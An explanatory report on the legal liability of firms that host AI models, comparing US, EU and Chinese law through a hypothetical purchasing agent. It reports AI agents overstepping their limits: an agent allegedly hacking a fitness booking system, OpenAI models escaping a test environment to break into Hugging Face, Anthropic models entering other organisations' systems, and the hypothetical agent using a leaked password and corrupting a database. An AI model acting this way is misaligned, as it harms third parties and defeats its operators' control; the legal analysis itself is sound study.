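# Liability of AI model hosts: its effect on monitoring and alignment, and its enforcement across borders

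## Who runs AI models and what host liability would mean

Host liability means that whoever runs an AI model is legally responsible for the harm the model does. A host is a firm or person that runs a model's weights and serves or uses the output. The weights are the billions of numbers, produced by training, that determine how the model responds. OpenAI is a host when people use ChatGPT. A hospital that downloads a free model and runs it on a rented server is also a host, even though it didn't train the model and doesn't own the chips.

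Liability has become a more pressing question with AI agents, which are models connected to tools that let them run code or log in to websites. The August 2026 Axios article *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* describes an Australian user who asked his agent to get him into a full fitness class. The agent allegedly hacked the booking system and removed someone else from the class. Even in this minor case, it is hard to say who should pay: the user, the firm that built the agent, the firm that ran the agent's model, the firm that trained that model, or the cloud company whose machines did the computing.

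### From the developer to the user

A model's developer is the firm that trains it. Some developers keep the weights private and run the model themselves. Others publish the weights, and anyone with enough hardware can then host the open-weight model. Published weights are usually stored in a repository, and Hugging Face runs the best-known one. A repository that only stores weights is closer to a library than to a host, but one that also sells hosting is a host for that part of its business.

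The host loads the model's weights onto chips and answers requests. The chips may belong to a hardware owner, a cloud or data-centre firm that rents out machines. The customer is the business or person who sends the requests or builds an agent on the model. One company can have several of these roles. For example, Google trains Gemini, owns data centres and answers requests.

What each party can see depends on where the model runs. The host's machines turn each prompt into long lists of numbers, called activations, pass them through the model layer by layer, and produce text a piece at a time. That text often includes a chain of thought, the reasoning that the model writes out before it answers or acts. Because the host controls the machines, it can record any of this. Customers do not normally get the activations, and many hosts give them only a summary of the chain of thought. The table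 shows what each party can usually see, though contracts can change this.

| Party | Prompts and outputs | Chain of thought | Activations | Tool calls | What it can stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Developer that does not host | No | No | No | No | Release of the weights; for a closed model, the host's permission to serve it |
| Host | Yes | Yes | Yes | The model's requests, and results that come back to it | Single requests, answers, accounts, the whole model |
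| Hardware owner | No | No | No | No | The host's use of the machines |
| Customer | Its own | Whatever the host passes on | No | Yes | The agent's tools, permissions and runs |
| Repository | No | No | No | No | Further downloads, but not copies already out |

A host may see only part of what happens when a model uses a tool. The model writes a request, and the customer's software often carries it out and sends the result back in the next prompt. The host of the Australian agent's model could therefore have read the commands and the replies, but it couldn't have seen the booking system directly.

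The hardware owner sees much less than the host. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) examines what hardware owners, which it calls "compute providers", already know about their tenants. Billing records and basic technical data probably let a provider tell training from large-scale serving and measure how much computing a tenant has used. The provider can't learn finer details, such as whether the tenant ran a particular safety test, without direct access to the tenant's code and data. It can cut a tenant off, but it has little basis for stopping one bad request among millions of good ones. The paper excludes firms that serve ready-made models from its definition of a compute provider, which matches the distinction between hardware owner and host.

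Hosts and customers can also change the model. *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* (Williams, Schuett and Anderljung, 2025) looks at firms that fine-tune someone else's model (train it further on their own examples) or add software that lets it use tools. Such changes can weaken the original developer's safety features, sometimes by accident. The firm making the change may know too little about the underlying model to spot the new risk, while the original developer cannot foresee everything that others will do with it. With an altered open-weight model, there may be nobody who both understands the model well and can see what it is doing, which is a problem for any rule that puts the whole responsibility on one party.

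### When a cloud firm serves another company's model

It is harder to tell the host from the hardware owner when a cloud firm sells a model it did not train. Amazon Web Services (AWS) offers Anthropic's Claude models through two services, which Anthropic's *Claude Platform on AWS* compares. The first, also called Claude Platform on AWS, became generally available on May 11, 2026 (AWS, 2026). Anthropic operates this service and processes the prompts and outputs, while AWS handles login, access control and billing. The second is Amazon Bedrock, where AWS operates the system and processes the data. A customer could therefore send the same prompt to the same model from one AWS account, and the host would depend on which service the customer used.

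According to AWS's *Data protection*, once a developer delivers a model to Bedrock, AWS copies the developer's software into accounts that the Bedrock team runs. The developer cannot access those accounts and sees no logs, prompts or answers. On that description, AWS is clearly the host.

The launch of Claude Fable 5 in June 2026 blurred the line between host and developer. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reports that customers who wanted the model on Bedrock had to let AWS send their prompts and outputs to Anthropic for 30 days' storage and human review. Anthropic said this was for safety, to catch novel attacks and jailbreaks, which are prompts that get round a model's safeguards. Chris Farris, a cloud security researcher, objected that Bedrock's entire value had been its neutrality between companies and model makers. After the model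 had been available for three days, Anthropic was able to have it switched off even though it was not the host, by asking AWS to withdraw it from all users and citing a US export control directive.

By October 2026 the model was available again, on different terms. AWS's *Data retention* states that AWS now does the human review inside its own systems and that the content does not go to Anthropic. Anthropic requires the review as a condition of access and decides which customers qualify for an exemption from storage. AWS (2026) described Fable 5.1 as one of Anthropic's "Covered Models" when it announced the model in September. The rules for this category on retention, safety review and access apply wherever a customer gets the model.

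In early June, AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection* described its checks as fully automated. By November 2026, AWS kept all Fable 5 and 5.1 traffic for up to 30 days for automated checks, though some eligible customers were exempt until the end of the year. AWS staff could now also read what the classifiers (programs that sort text by type of harm) had flagged, and AWS could suspend customers who broke the rules. So far as these documents show, the extra monitoring came from a developer's contract terms rather than from any liability rule.

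AWS also tells customers that they are responsible for what they put into Bedrock and for what it generates. That may settle who is responsible between AWS and a customer who accepted the terms, but a third party whose computers an agent has damaged never agreed to them.

When Claude runs on Bedrock, AWS can read and block each request, while Anthropic trained the model and sets conditions on its use. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, told Axios that the leading AI developers are often best placed to bear primary responsibility, but that firms that host and deploy models may deserve a share when their choices contribute to the harm. If only hosts were liable, AWS would be responsible and would have to recover what it could from Anthropic by contract.

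### The proposal of July 2026

*We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI*, a July 2026 post on the discussion forum LessWrong, argues that anyone who deploys a model should be liable for what it does "as if the company itself took those actions". Where liability depends on intent, a court would examine whether the model had that intent, even if nobody at the company did. The post followed OpenAI's disclosure that one of its models had broken into Hugging Face's systems.

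The post applies host liability to five cases. OpenAI would be treated as if it had hacked Hugging Face itself. If Gemini had a part in a suicide or a terrorist attack, a court would hold Google liable if a private individual who had behaved the same way would be criminally liable. Anthropic is responsible when it runs Claude on Google's hardware. When Google runs Kimi, an open-weight model from the Chinese firm Moonshot AI, on its own hardware, Google is responsible, even though it had no part in training the model. A private person who runs a model from DeepSeek, another Chinese developer of open-weight models, is personally responsible for it, whether it runs at home or in a rented cloud.

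The examples involving Google's machines confused some readers. One commenter thought the rule made hardware owners liable, and objected that cloud firms would then have to monitor their tenants. The author replied that the duty falls on the deployer, not the hardware owner, and offered to rewrite the example. Another commenter asked who the deployer is when someone uses Claude through its website, since the user could be said to "run" the model. The author answered that both the user and Anthropic can be liable, as if the user were talking to an Anthropic employee. A user who asks Claude to commit a crime is liable for asking, and Anthropic is liable if Claude commits it. If the request was innocent but Claude broke the law while carrying it out, only Anthropic is at fault. The examples don't include Bedrock, but the Kimi case suggests that AWS would be liable for Claude there.

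The rule rests on the author's claim that regulation works best when the one party most able to prevent a harm bears full responsibility for it, regardless of fault. Because paperwork showing that it was careful would not reduce what it owes, a firm in that position can save money only by reducing harm. The post concludes that AI companies would "invest significantly more in safeguarding and interpretability" (interpretability is the study of what goes on inside a model). Firms could not avoid liability by switching to an open-weight model, because whoever deploys it stays liable. The argument is plausible, but it is a prediction. The post appeals to the history of regulation without naming a case, and does not estimate how much more any firm would spend.

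### Four kinds of liability

Much of the disagreement under the post is about which kind of liability the author means. The most familiar kind is negligence, which makes a party liable only if it failed to take reasonable care. One commenter gives the example of a parked delivery truck that rolls down a hill and kills someone. The delivery company is liable if the driver forgot the brake or the company neglected the truck's maintenance, but it may owe nothing if the cause was bad luck. For a host, the dispute would be over what a reasonable host tests and monitors, and Axios notes that norms on this are still emerging.

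Under strict liability, a defendant is liable for harm no matter how careful it was. If a farmer's animals wander onto a neighbour's land and ruin the crop, the farmer pays, however good the fence was. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told Axios that American courts are unlikely to hold AI makers strictly liable under current law, at least if the courts see AI as socially useful. Even in American product law, "strict liability" is often less strict than the term suggests. *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part II)* points out that the American Law Institute's 1998 guidance has judges weigh a design's risks against its usefulness, which is more like a negligence test. A model's harmful tendencies would probably count as a design flaw, if a court treated the model as a product.

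Vicarious liability is liability for someone else's wrongful act. If a delivery driver runs a red light on his round and hits a cyclist, his employer pays, even if it hired and trained him with care. But the employer is liable only if the driver did wrong, a condition that is hard to apply to AI agents. LawAI's *Why Give AI Agents Actual Legal Duties?* explains that the law imposes duties on persons and that AI agents are not persons, so strictly speaking an agent has no duty to break.

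Under criminal liability the state punishes the offender, whereas the other kinds of liability make someone compensate a victim. It usually requires a guilty state of mind, so a person who deliberately breaks into a company's server to steal files commits a crime, but someone who gets in by accident generally does not. A company can also be guilty of a crime that an employee commits on its behalf, and *We should push for no-fault liability for actions taken by AI* would extend this rule to models. This proposal drew the most resistance. One commenter accepts that a dog's owner should pay for a bite victim's stitches, but finds it absurd to treat the owner as though he had bitten the victim himself. Another doubts that treating models like employees would achieve much, since American prosecutors seldom charge a company over one-off misconduct by junior staff. The author replies that an AI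 is far more like an employee than a dog, that prosecutors would act on a regular pattern of misconduct, and that the usual penalty would be a fine. The author's aim is for firms to invest enough in safeguards to keep their fines far below their profits.

The proposal combines elements of strict and vicarious liability. As in strict liability, it doesn't matter how careful the host was. But liability also depends on whether the model did something that would be wrong if a person did it, which is closer to vicarious liability. In the comments, the author accepts that a host should not be liable if its model gave advice on buying a gun and had no way of knowing that the buyer was a terrorist. Strict liability gives no such defence to a farmer whose cattle stray.

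"No-fault" is the least accurate term in the title. As a commenter pointed out, strict liability and no-fault liability both spare the victim from proving negligence, but under a no-fault scheme a central government fund usually pays, as New Zealand's Accident Compensation Corporation does. The host that caused the damage then doesn't pay, and unless the fund charges riskier hosts more, hosts are no longer under pressure to spend on safeguards.

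The intent test would also turn the host's own records into evidence. The author proposes that a court read the model's chain of thought to see whether the model recognised that it was breaking into something. A commenter asked what would happen if the model wrote no chain of thought or the host kept no log. In that case, the author would accept evidence from the model's activations, or a judgement of intent based on the outcome. A host that reads and stores its models' reasoning might prevent more crimes, but it would also have more evidence to hand over to a prosecutor.

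The value of host liability depends on three questions. The first is whether it leads hosts to monitor their models or gives them reasons not to. The second is whether a court can enforce it against a host in another country, since anyone with enough hardware can run Kimi or DeepSeek from almost anywhere. The third is whether AI becomes safer if hosts monitor their models and pay damages, or whether the dangerous work moves to hosts that no claimant can hold liable.

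## Which hosts the law now holds responsible

The United States, the European Union and China all lack a general rule that makes a host pay for any harm its model causes. Victims have to rely on older laws on negligence, defective products and hacking, and on a few newer AI statutes. This section follows one imaginary case through all three systems to show how far these laws cover hosts.

A retailer builds a purchasing agent on Kimi and pays an American cloud company to host the model. The retailer asks the agent to find the cheapest supplier of a part. The agent comes across a password exposed online, uses it to log in to a supplier's server, copies a confidential price list and corrupts a database. Nobody at the retailer or the cloud company intended this. The supplier spends $200,000 on repairs and tries to recover the money.

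The retailer is the obvious defendant, because it chose the task and gave the agent its tools. Moonshot AI, which trained the model, is in China. The host has money and could have read the agent's commands as the model wrote them, but it didn't train the model or choose the task. In each legal system, the supplier's best claim against the host is that it was careless.

### Negligence in the United States

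American law does not treat the agent itself as a wrongdoer. *It Wasn’t Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), an overview by the American law firm Dickinson Wright, explains that the *Restatement (Third) of Agency*, an influential summary of case law, treats a computer program as an instrument of the person who uses it. The retailer therefore can't blame the agent as though it were a disobedient employee. The same principle helps the host, which can argue that the retailer was the one using the program.

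A negligence claim has four elements, a former Federal Trade Commission (FTC) official said at a congressional discussion in October (quoted in Keith, 2026, *Panel*). The host must have owed the supplier a duty of care and failed to take reasonable precautions, and that failure must have caused an injury that the law recognises.

The host's best defence is probably that it owed no duty. American courts do not usually hold one party liable for failing to stop another from doing harm, unless the two have a special relationship, such as jailer and prisoner. The host would say that the retailer ran the agent and the host only supplied a service. The supplier would reply that the host's own machines generated the commands that broke into the supplier's server, so the host directly helped to cause the harm. Courts have not yet settled which description is right.

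Liability also depends heavily on whether a reasonable host would have foreseen the break-in. After the incidents of July 2026, it is harder for a host to call such a break-in far-fetched than it was a few years ago. Mondaq's *AI Gone Rogue* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and took about 17,000 actions in under two days as they broke into Hugging Face. Anthropic then disclosed that its models had entered the systems of three organisations, two of which had not noticed. Mondaq's legal briefing *Autonomous Hacking* concludes that such conduct is now a foreseeable legal risk for companies that deploy agents.

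In these incidents, unlike in the supplier's case, both companies were testing their models' hacking abilities, and OpenAI had deliberately reduced the safeguards. A host that serves Kimi to a retailer could still argue that nothing about the account suggested a break-in was likely.

If the court finds that the host owed a duty, the parties would then argue over what the host should have done. Keith reports that the OpenAI incident raised questions about whether the company had isolated its training environment, monitored its agents and reacted quickly enough. The supplier would ask the host similar questions. It could point out that AWS scans Claude traffic on Bedrock for abuse, and ask why this host didn't scan Kimi traffic. The supplier might win even if no host scanned traffic. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), an American appeals court faulted tugboat owners for not carrying radio receivers,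 although few of their competitors carried them.

The supplier's claim may still fail because many states do not allow negligence claims for purely financial harm, and courts disagree about whether corrupted data counts as damaged property. The supplier would also have to trace the break-in to something the host did or failed to do. The panellists in October warned that this kind of claim gets harder when several parties have modified an open model.

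### The model as a defective product

In a product liability claim, the supplier might not need to prove carelessness, but it would need to show that the model is a product and was defective. The best-known American ruling on this is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in which a mother sued a chatbot company over her son's suicide. The company argued that it provided a service, which product law doesn't cover. In May 2025 a federal court in Florida let the product claims go ahead. According to Moody's, in *Section 230 immunity for AI chatbot lawsuits 2026*, the court tied those claims to alleged design flaws, such as the lack of age checks and reporting tools, rather than to the ideas the chatbot expressed.

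*Garcia* is a weak precedent on the supplier's liability. The National Law Review notes that it was an early ruling by a single trial court under Florida law, and the parties settled in January 2026 before trial. Character Technologies had also built the chatbot it served, so the court had no reason to consider the liability of a host that runs someone else's model.

Product law often covers sellers as well as manufacturers, and a host that charges for access to Kimi looks something like a seller. Many states let a seller escape strict liability by identifying the manufacturer. New Jersey does too, unless the manufacturer has no presence in the United States or no assets there that a court can seize. If Moonshot fell under that exception, a host could be liable for Kimi where it would not be liable for an American company's model. The supplier would still have to prove a defect, and product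 law, like negligence law, often excludes purely financial losses.

### Hacking law and the intent requirement

Financial losses do count under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the main federal law against hacking. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026), a claimant must show that the defendant intentionally accessed a protected computer without authorisation, or beyond what it was authorised to do, and thereby obtained information and caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year. The supplier's repair bill exceeds that amount, but the supplier would have difficulty showing that the host acted intentionally, because the host didn't know that the break-in was happening.

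Mondaq suggests a way round this. A company that disabled a model's safeguards and left it connected to the internet might be liable under section 1030(a)(5)(B) of the Act, which covers damage caused recklessly. But the offence also requires intentional, unauthorised access to a computer, which weakens the argument. The Act also rules out civil claims for negligently designed software, so the supplier could not use it simply to argue that Kimi was badly made.

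Paul Ohm, a law professor at Georgetown University, raised the same problem at a Senate hearing on September 30. Roll Call's *Senators debate liability for ‘rogue’ AI agents* (2026) reports his view that hacking laws may be of limited use because their intent standard was written for human offenders. He thought ordinary tort law (the law of civil wrongs, including negligence) could adapt, and urged Congress to adopt strict liability for AI developers. If "developer" means the firm that trained the model, his proposal would cover Moonshot but not the host.

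### Amazon v. Perplexity

Even if the supplier could prove intent, it would also have to show that the host was the one who "accessed" its server. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on this question in *Amazon v. Perplexity* on August 4, 2026. WSGR's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) describes the court as the first federal appeals court to consider how the CFAA applies to AI agents.

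Perplexity's Comet browser has an assistant that can shop on a user's behalf. Amazon sued Perplexity because the assistant entered customers' password-protected accounts without identifying itself as an AI agent, in breach of Amazon's terms. In March a lower court ordered Perplexity to stop. The appeals court lifted the order because the user, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers, and Perplexity had only supplied a tool.

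The ruling depended on the route the data took. The assistant took screenshots on the user's computer and sent them to Perplexity's servers, which sent back instructions for navigating the site. The user's computer carried out these instructions, so Perplexity's servers never contacted Amazon's directly. By contrast, in the earlier case *Facebook v. Power Ventures*, the defendant's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook's platform. *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon* (McCarthy, 2026) quotes the court's conclusion that the assistant "is a tool, not a person". The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users of agents to criminal charges.

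The host of Kimi does much the same job as Perplexity's servers. It receives text from the retailer's software and returns commands, which the retailer's machines carry out. By the court's reasoning, the retailer accessed the supplier's server and the host did not. That could change if the host also ran the agent's browser or code on its own machines, which would then contact the supplier directly. Cooley notes that an AI company could also be liable if it had more control over the agent.

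This distinction may give hosts a reason to leave tools on the customer's computer, where hosts see less of what an agent does. Eric Goldman, the law professor whose blog published McCarthy's post, expects courts to look more closely at what each provider does for its users. Nobody yet knows at what point a provider becomes the one acting. Goldman predicts inconsistent rulings and high defence costs.

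The ruling covers only the CFAA and a similar California law, and the court said it was not deciding whether Perplexity could be liable in tort. It was also a preliminary assessment of Amazon's chances of winning. Amazon asked the full court to reconsider (Konnath, 2026, *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*), but the court left the ruling in place on September 10 (MediaPost, 2026, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*). Amazon has since amended its complaint. At a hearing on November 20, the trial judge indicated that at least one claim, about tinkering by Perplexity's own employees, might be viable (Eslinger, 2026, *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*).

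This ruling would help OpenAI less in a case over the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI was running the agents for its own purposes, so no outside user could be said to have accessed Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI's stronger defence under the CFAA is that nobody at the company intended the break-in.

### California's AB 316 and Section 230

California's AB 316, in force since January 1, 2026, bars a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI from arguing in its defense that the AI caused the harm autonomously (National Law Review, *U.S. AI Law*, 2026). The retailer clearly used AI. The host arguably did too, since it ran Kimi to earn money, but "used" could also be read to cover only the customer.

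The law's effect is modest because it removes a defence without creating a new claim. The supplier would still have to prove negligence or some other wrong. The host could still argue that it could not have foreseen the break-in, or that the retailer was more to blame.

Hosts might also invoke Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 law that protects online services from being treated as the publisher of information that someone else provided. Because of it, a forum usually isn't liable for a user's defamatory post. Whether it covers AI output depends on who provided the output. The law counts anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing information as its provider, and a host whose machines compose a new answer seems to fit that description. The host of Kimi could reply that the prompt came from the retailer and the weights from Moonshot, but neither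 of them wrote the command that broke into the server.

The Supreme Court has not ruled on this question. At a hearing in *Gonzalez v. Google* in 2023, Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested that AI-generated content might fall outside the protection. The host in the supplier's case has a further problem, because the complaint is about a break-in, not anything the host published.

Section 230 has also come up in the debate over new AI laws. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Design Obligation or Third-Party Liability?* discusses a White House framework that advises states not to hold developers liable when other people use their models to break the law. That advice would help a developer whose customer set out to commit a crime. It fits the supplier's case poorly, because the retailer made a lawful request and the agent broke the law on its own.

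### What the American bills would change

Several bills would make it easier to sue over AI, but they differ in whether they cover a host that did not train the model and whether they would help a company hacked by an AI agent. The table applies them to the supplier's claim.

| Proposal | Covers the host of Kimi? | Covers a hacked company? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Uncertain; clearer if the host also runs the agent | Yes | Pending in Congress |
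| CLAIM Act | Probably not, unless "developer" has a wide meaning | Yes, if it can sue as a third party | Draft |
| AI LEAD Act | Yes, as a "deployer", but with limited liability | Apparently | Pending in Congress |
| Trump America AI Act | Yes, if it substantially modifies or deliberately misuses the model | Possibly | Discussion draft |
| New Jersey A5607 | Probably, if it makes a chatbot available | Not unless it was a user | In committee |

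Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Chris Murphy, a Democrat, announced the AI Agent Accountability Act on October 1. MeriTalk reports that the bill would apply the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) to operators who knowingly run an agent that "recklessly causes" hacking damage or loss. A developer would face civil and criminal liability if it failed to put reasonable safeguards in place when it knew, or had reason to know, that its agent could hack. The US attorney general and state attorneys general could also sue to stop operators and developers from committing hacking offences.

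For operators, the important change is in what they must have known to be liable. The retailer knew it was running an agent, though it did not know about the break-in. It is less clear how an agent can be reckless, since recklessness is a state of mind and the law treats the agent as a tool. A court would probably look at how the operator had set the agent up. That would fit what Hawley wrote in an article quoted in MeriTalk's *Hawley Calls for New AI Regulations, Liability Rules*, that users would be liable when they deploy agents "in a reckless way".

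The test for developers is close to negligence. After the incidents of July 2026, a developer of a leading model would find it hard to deny having reason to know about hacking, so most disputes would be about whether its safeguards were reasonable. Murphy said the bill would force the heads of big AI companies to develop AI responsibly or face prison.

The host falls between these two groups. In ordinary language, the retailer operates the agent and Moonshot developed the model. The host runs the model and may not know that the retailer has connected it to tools. If courts read "operator" narrowly, they could hold the retailer, and perhaps Moonshot, liable but not the host, even though the host produced every command. A host that sells complete agents and runs their tools would be much easier to describe as an operator.

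Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, released her draft CLAIM Act on October 7. *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reports that the bill would clarify developers' liability for harm caused by their agents and make it easier for third parties, such as the supplier, to sue. *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* (Grande, 2026) also describes the draft as aimed at developers. A host that serves an unmodified open-weight model would probably fall outside the bill, unless the final text defines "developer" broadly.

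The AI LEAD Act, which Hawley and the Democratic senator Dick Durbin introduced in September 2025, has wider definitions. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Section by Section AI LEAD Act* defines a deployer as someone who "uses or operates" a product for itself or for "use by a third party", which describes a host well. Developers include anyone who substantially modifies the product, so a host that fine-tuned Kimi heavily could be liable as a developer. The bill's text, the Senate Judiciary Committee's *AI LEAD Act*, has sections on harm to businesses as well as consumers.

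A host that is covered may still not have to pay. Barnes & Thornburg's *New Federal Legislation Proposes Product Liability Standards for AI Systems* explains that deployers may be liable for unauthorised modifications or misuse, but can ask a court to drop them from a case if the developer is available and solvent. The host of an American model would usually be able to leave the case, but a host of Kimi might have to stay if Moonshot did not appear in court. This would give hosts a reason to prefer models from developers that a claimant can sue, although these are not necessarily the safest models.

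The Trump America AI Act, a discussion draft that Republican senator Marsha Blackburn released in March 2026, takes a similar approach. Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes To AI Liability* (2026) explains that the draft would treat deployers as developers if they substantially modified a product or intentionally misused it. A host that served Kimi unchanged and tried to prevent misuse would seem not to count as a developer under this rule. If a developer and a deployer both contributed to the harm, a claimant could recover the full amount from either. The draft would also repeal Section 230 two years after becoming law.

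Any of the federal bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027, will lapse. Their sponsors can reintroduce them, but the bills get new numbers and have to go back through committee. Drafts such as Trahan's don't lapse in the same way, since they aren't yet formal bills.

The next Congress may be more receptive to a liability bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that Democrats won majorities in both chambers in November, including 56 of the 100 Senate seats. Trahan and Murphy will therefore be in the majority and Hawley in the minority. Most bills need 60 Senate votes to overcome delaying tactics, so one on liability would probably still need Republican support. President Trump has repeatedly rejected further AI regulation and could veto the bill.

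### New Jersey's strict liability bill

New Jersey's A5607 is closer to true strict liability than any of the federal proposals. The National Law Review reports that the bill would make providers liable for any injury a user suffers from using their chatbot, even if they had taken all reasonable care and had no contract with the user. A "chatbot provider" is anyone who "creates, distributes, or otherwise makes available a chatbot". The bill would therefore cover a host that offered Kimi as a chat service, even if the host hadn't trained the model, and it might cover a business that put someone else's chatbot on its website.

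The supplier would still get nothing, because it was never a user of the chatbot. The bill was written for people whom a chatbot harms in conversation, and it gives no similar protection to strangers whom an agent harms. Whether a purchasing agent counts as a chatbot is also debatable, since the definition requires software that simulates human conversation.

The bill would directly require some monitoring. Providers would have to assess the risks to users every month and reduce those they found. They usually could not keep chat logs for more than two years or use adults' data for training without consent. However, the bill would not count tests for risks to users as training, or analysis of logs for users' safety as prohibited profiling. Each violation would carry a $5,000 civil penalty.

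A New Jersey Assembly committee approved A5607 on October 19 and sent it to the Appropriations Committee, but neither house has passed it. The bill remains pending in the current legislative session, which runs until January 2028.

### The cases against OpenAI

The first cases over rogue agents involve a company that both trained and hosted its models, so they will not settle how to divide responsibility between a developer and a separate host. They could still show whether courts accept the claim that nobody intended the harm.

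Legal Advocates for Safe Science & Technology (LASST), a nonprofit, has sued OpenAI under California's Unfair Competition Law and the state's computer-access law, which Amazon also tried to use against Perplexity. LASST may have an easier argument than Amazon about who accessed the computers, since OpenAI was running its own agents, but it must show that it is entitled to sue over attacks on others. Dickinson Wright reports that OpenAI is fighting the case. The company points out that it published a technical report, slowed its development and held back a model that did not meet its safety standards.

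Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, has sued both OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. His case relies on consumer protection law, so he does not have to show that anyone at OpenAI intended to hack. He wants a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without safety measures approved by a third party, and from advertising ChatGPT as safe or reliable. Dickinson Wright's November 9 article described that request as still pending. Such an order would affect OpenAI's development work more directly than a damages award, but would not compensate the companies that OpenAI's agents attacked.

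An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on September 30 that the agency had also opened an industry-wide inquiry that includes OpenAI and Anthropic. The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices, but an inquiry does not mean it has found any.

A separate group of product liability claims against OpenAI is pending in a San Francisco court. The claims are closer to *Garcia* than to the Hugging Face incident, so they are more likely to clarify hosts' duties to users than their duties to strangers.

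### The European Union

The EU's new Product Liability Directive, adopted in 2024, sets stricter rules on defective products that reach the market after December 9, 2026. Each member state has to write the directive into its own law.

The directive treats software as a product, whether it is installed on a device or supplied through the cloud. This settles the question the court in *Garcia* faced. A claimant has to prove that a defective product caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts can consider whether the product continues to learn and whether it meets cybersecurity requirements.

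Most of the liability falls on the manufacturer, a term that covers any company that develops a product, has someone else develop it, or sells it under its own name or trademark. A host that offered Kimi under its own brand could therefore count as the manufacturer even though Moonshot trained the model. The host's status would be less certain if it kept the name Kimi and changed nothing. The supplier's lawyers might argue that the hosting is a "related service", meaning a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. The directive treats such services as components, and the maker of a defective component can also be liable.

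A host also takes on a manufacturer's liability if it substantially modifies a model outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it. Unless a safety rule sets a different threshold, a modification is substantial if it changes the product's performance, purpose or type in a way the original manufacturer did not foresee in its risk assessment, and also creates a new hazard or increases the risk. Fine-tuning Kimi to remove its refusals could meet this test, but fine-tuning it to correct its spelling would not. If the manufacturer is outside the EU, a claimant may be able to claim against an importer or authorised representative.

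The directive exempts free and open-source software supplied outside a commercial activity. A hobbyist who publishes a model for free could qualify, but a company that includes the same model in a paid product would be liable for its defects. Whether Moonshot qualifies might depend on how far its free release served its commercial business.

Once a claimant has shown that their claim is plausible, a court can order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence, within limits that protect trade secrets. A host might have to hand over its logs of the agent's commands and any written reasoning it had kept. If the defendant fails to disclose the evidence, the court presumes that the product was defective. The court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the technology makes proof excessively difficult and the claimant has shown that the defect or link is likely.

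None of this would help the supplier recover its $200,000, because only individuals can claim compensation under the directive. It covers injury, damage to private property, and the loss or corruption of data that is not used professionally. If the agent had also deleted family photographs from the supplier's server, the people who owned them might have a claim.

The supplier would instead have to use national law, which often requires proof of fault. The European Commission proposed an AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make such claims easier. It would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk AI systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had led to the AI's harmful output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement, and it did so later that year. Individuals can use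 the new product rules, but the withdrawal removed the main EU proposal that might have helped a hacked business.

The EU's AI Act gives regulators powers over AI companies but does not give victims a general right to damages. Under the Act, a provider develops an AI system or model, or has one developed, and supplies it under its own name. A deployer uses an AI system under its own authority in the course of its work. Moonshot is the provider of the Kimi model. The retailer may be both the provider and the deployer of its agent.

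The host doesn't clearly fit either role, because it did not develop Kimi and the retailer decides how the agent is used. Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, a company that modifies a general-purpose model can become the provider of the modified version. The suggested threshold is one third of the computing power used to train the original, and most fine-tuning uses far less. A host that serves a lightly altered model can therefore avoid the provider's duties for general-purpose models, even if the alteration has made the model more dangerous. A victim might use a breach of the AI Act as evidence of fault under national law, but only if the defendant had a duty under the Act.

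### China

China puts more responsibility on whoever serves a model to the public. Its Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, define a service provider as anyone who uses the technology to offer a service, including through a programming interface, regardless of who trained the model. When providers discover illegal content, they must stop generating it, take steps to prevent it from recurring and report it to the authorities. If they find that a user is breaking the law, they must warn the user or restrict the service, and they must also keep records and report the matter.

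A Chinese company that offered Kimi to the public would therefore have regulatory duties as its host. But the Measures do not create a simple right to compensation, so courts have had to decide how those duties affect ordinary claims.

In February 2024, the Guangzhou Internet Court held a company liable for copyright infringement. The company's website let users generate pictures of Ultraman, a Japanese superhero, with a model it accessed through another firm's interface. The court ordered the company to pay 10,000 yuan (about $1,400) and criticised it for having no proper complaints system, failing to warn users about infringement and not labelling the images as AI-generated. But the court refused to order the company to remove Ultraman from the training data, because the company hadn't trained the model.

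In a Hangzhou case, users of a platform for training and sharing their own image models uploaded pictures of Ultraman to make LoRAs, small add-on files that adapt an existing model to a particular subject or style. Other users could then use these files to generate new pictures. The court found that the platform had helped its users infringe but had not itself infringed, and ordered it to pay 30,000 yuan. An appeals court upheld the ruling in December 2024.

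The Hangzhou courts judged the platform by what it should have known and could have done, and did not make it liable for everything its users created. Ultraman was famous, the infringing material was easy to find, and the platform made money from the service but had not taken reasonable steps to prevent the infringement. This standard resembles negligence more than strict liability. It also means that a host's liability depends partly on what it has noticed, as it does under safe harbours that a host loses once it knows about a violation.

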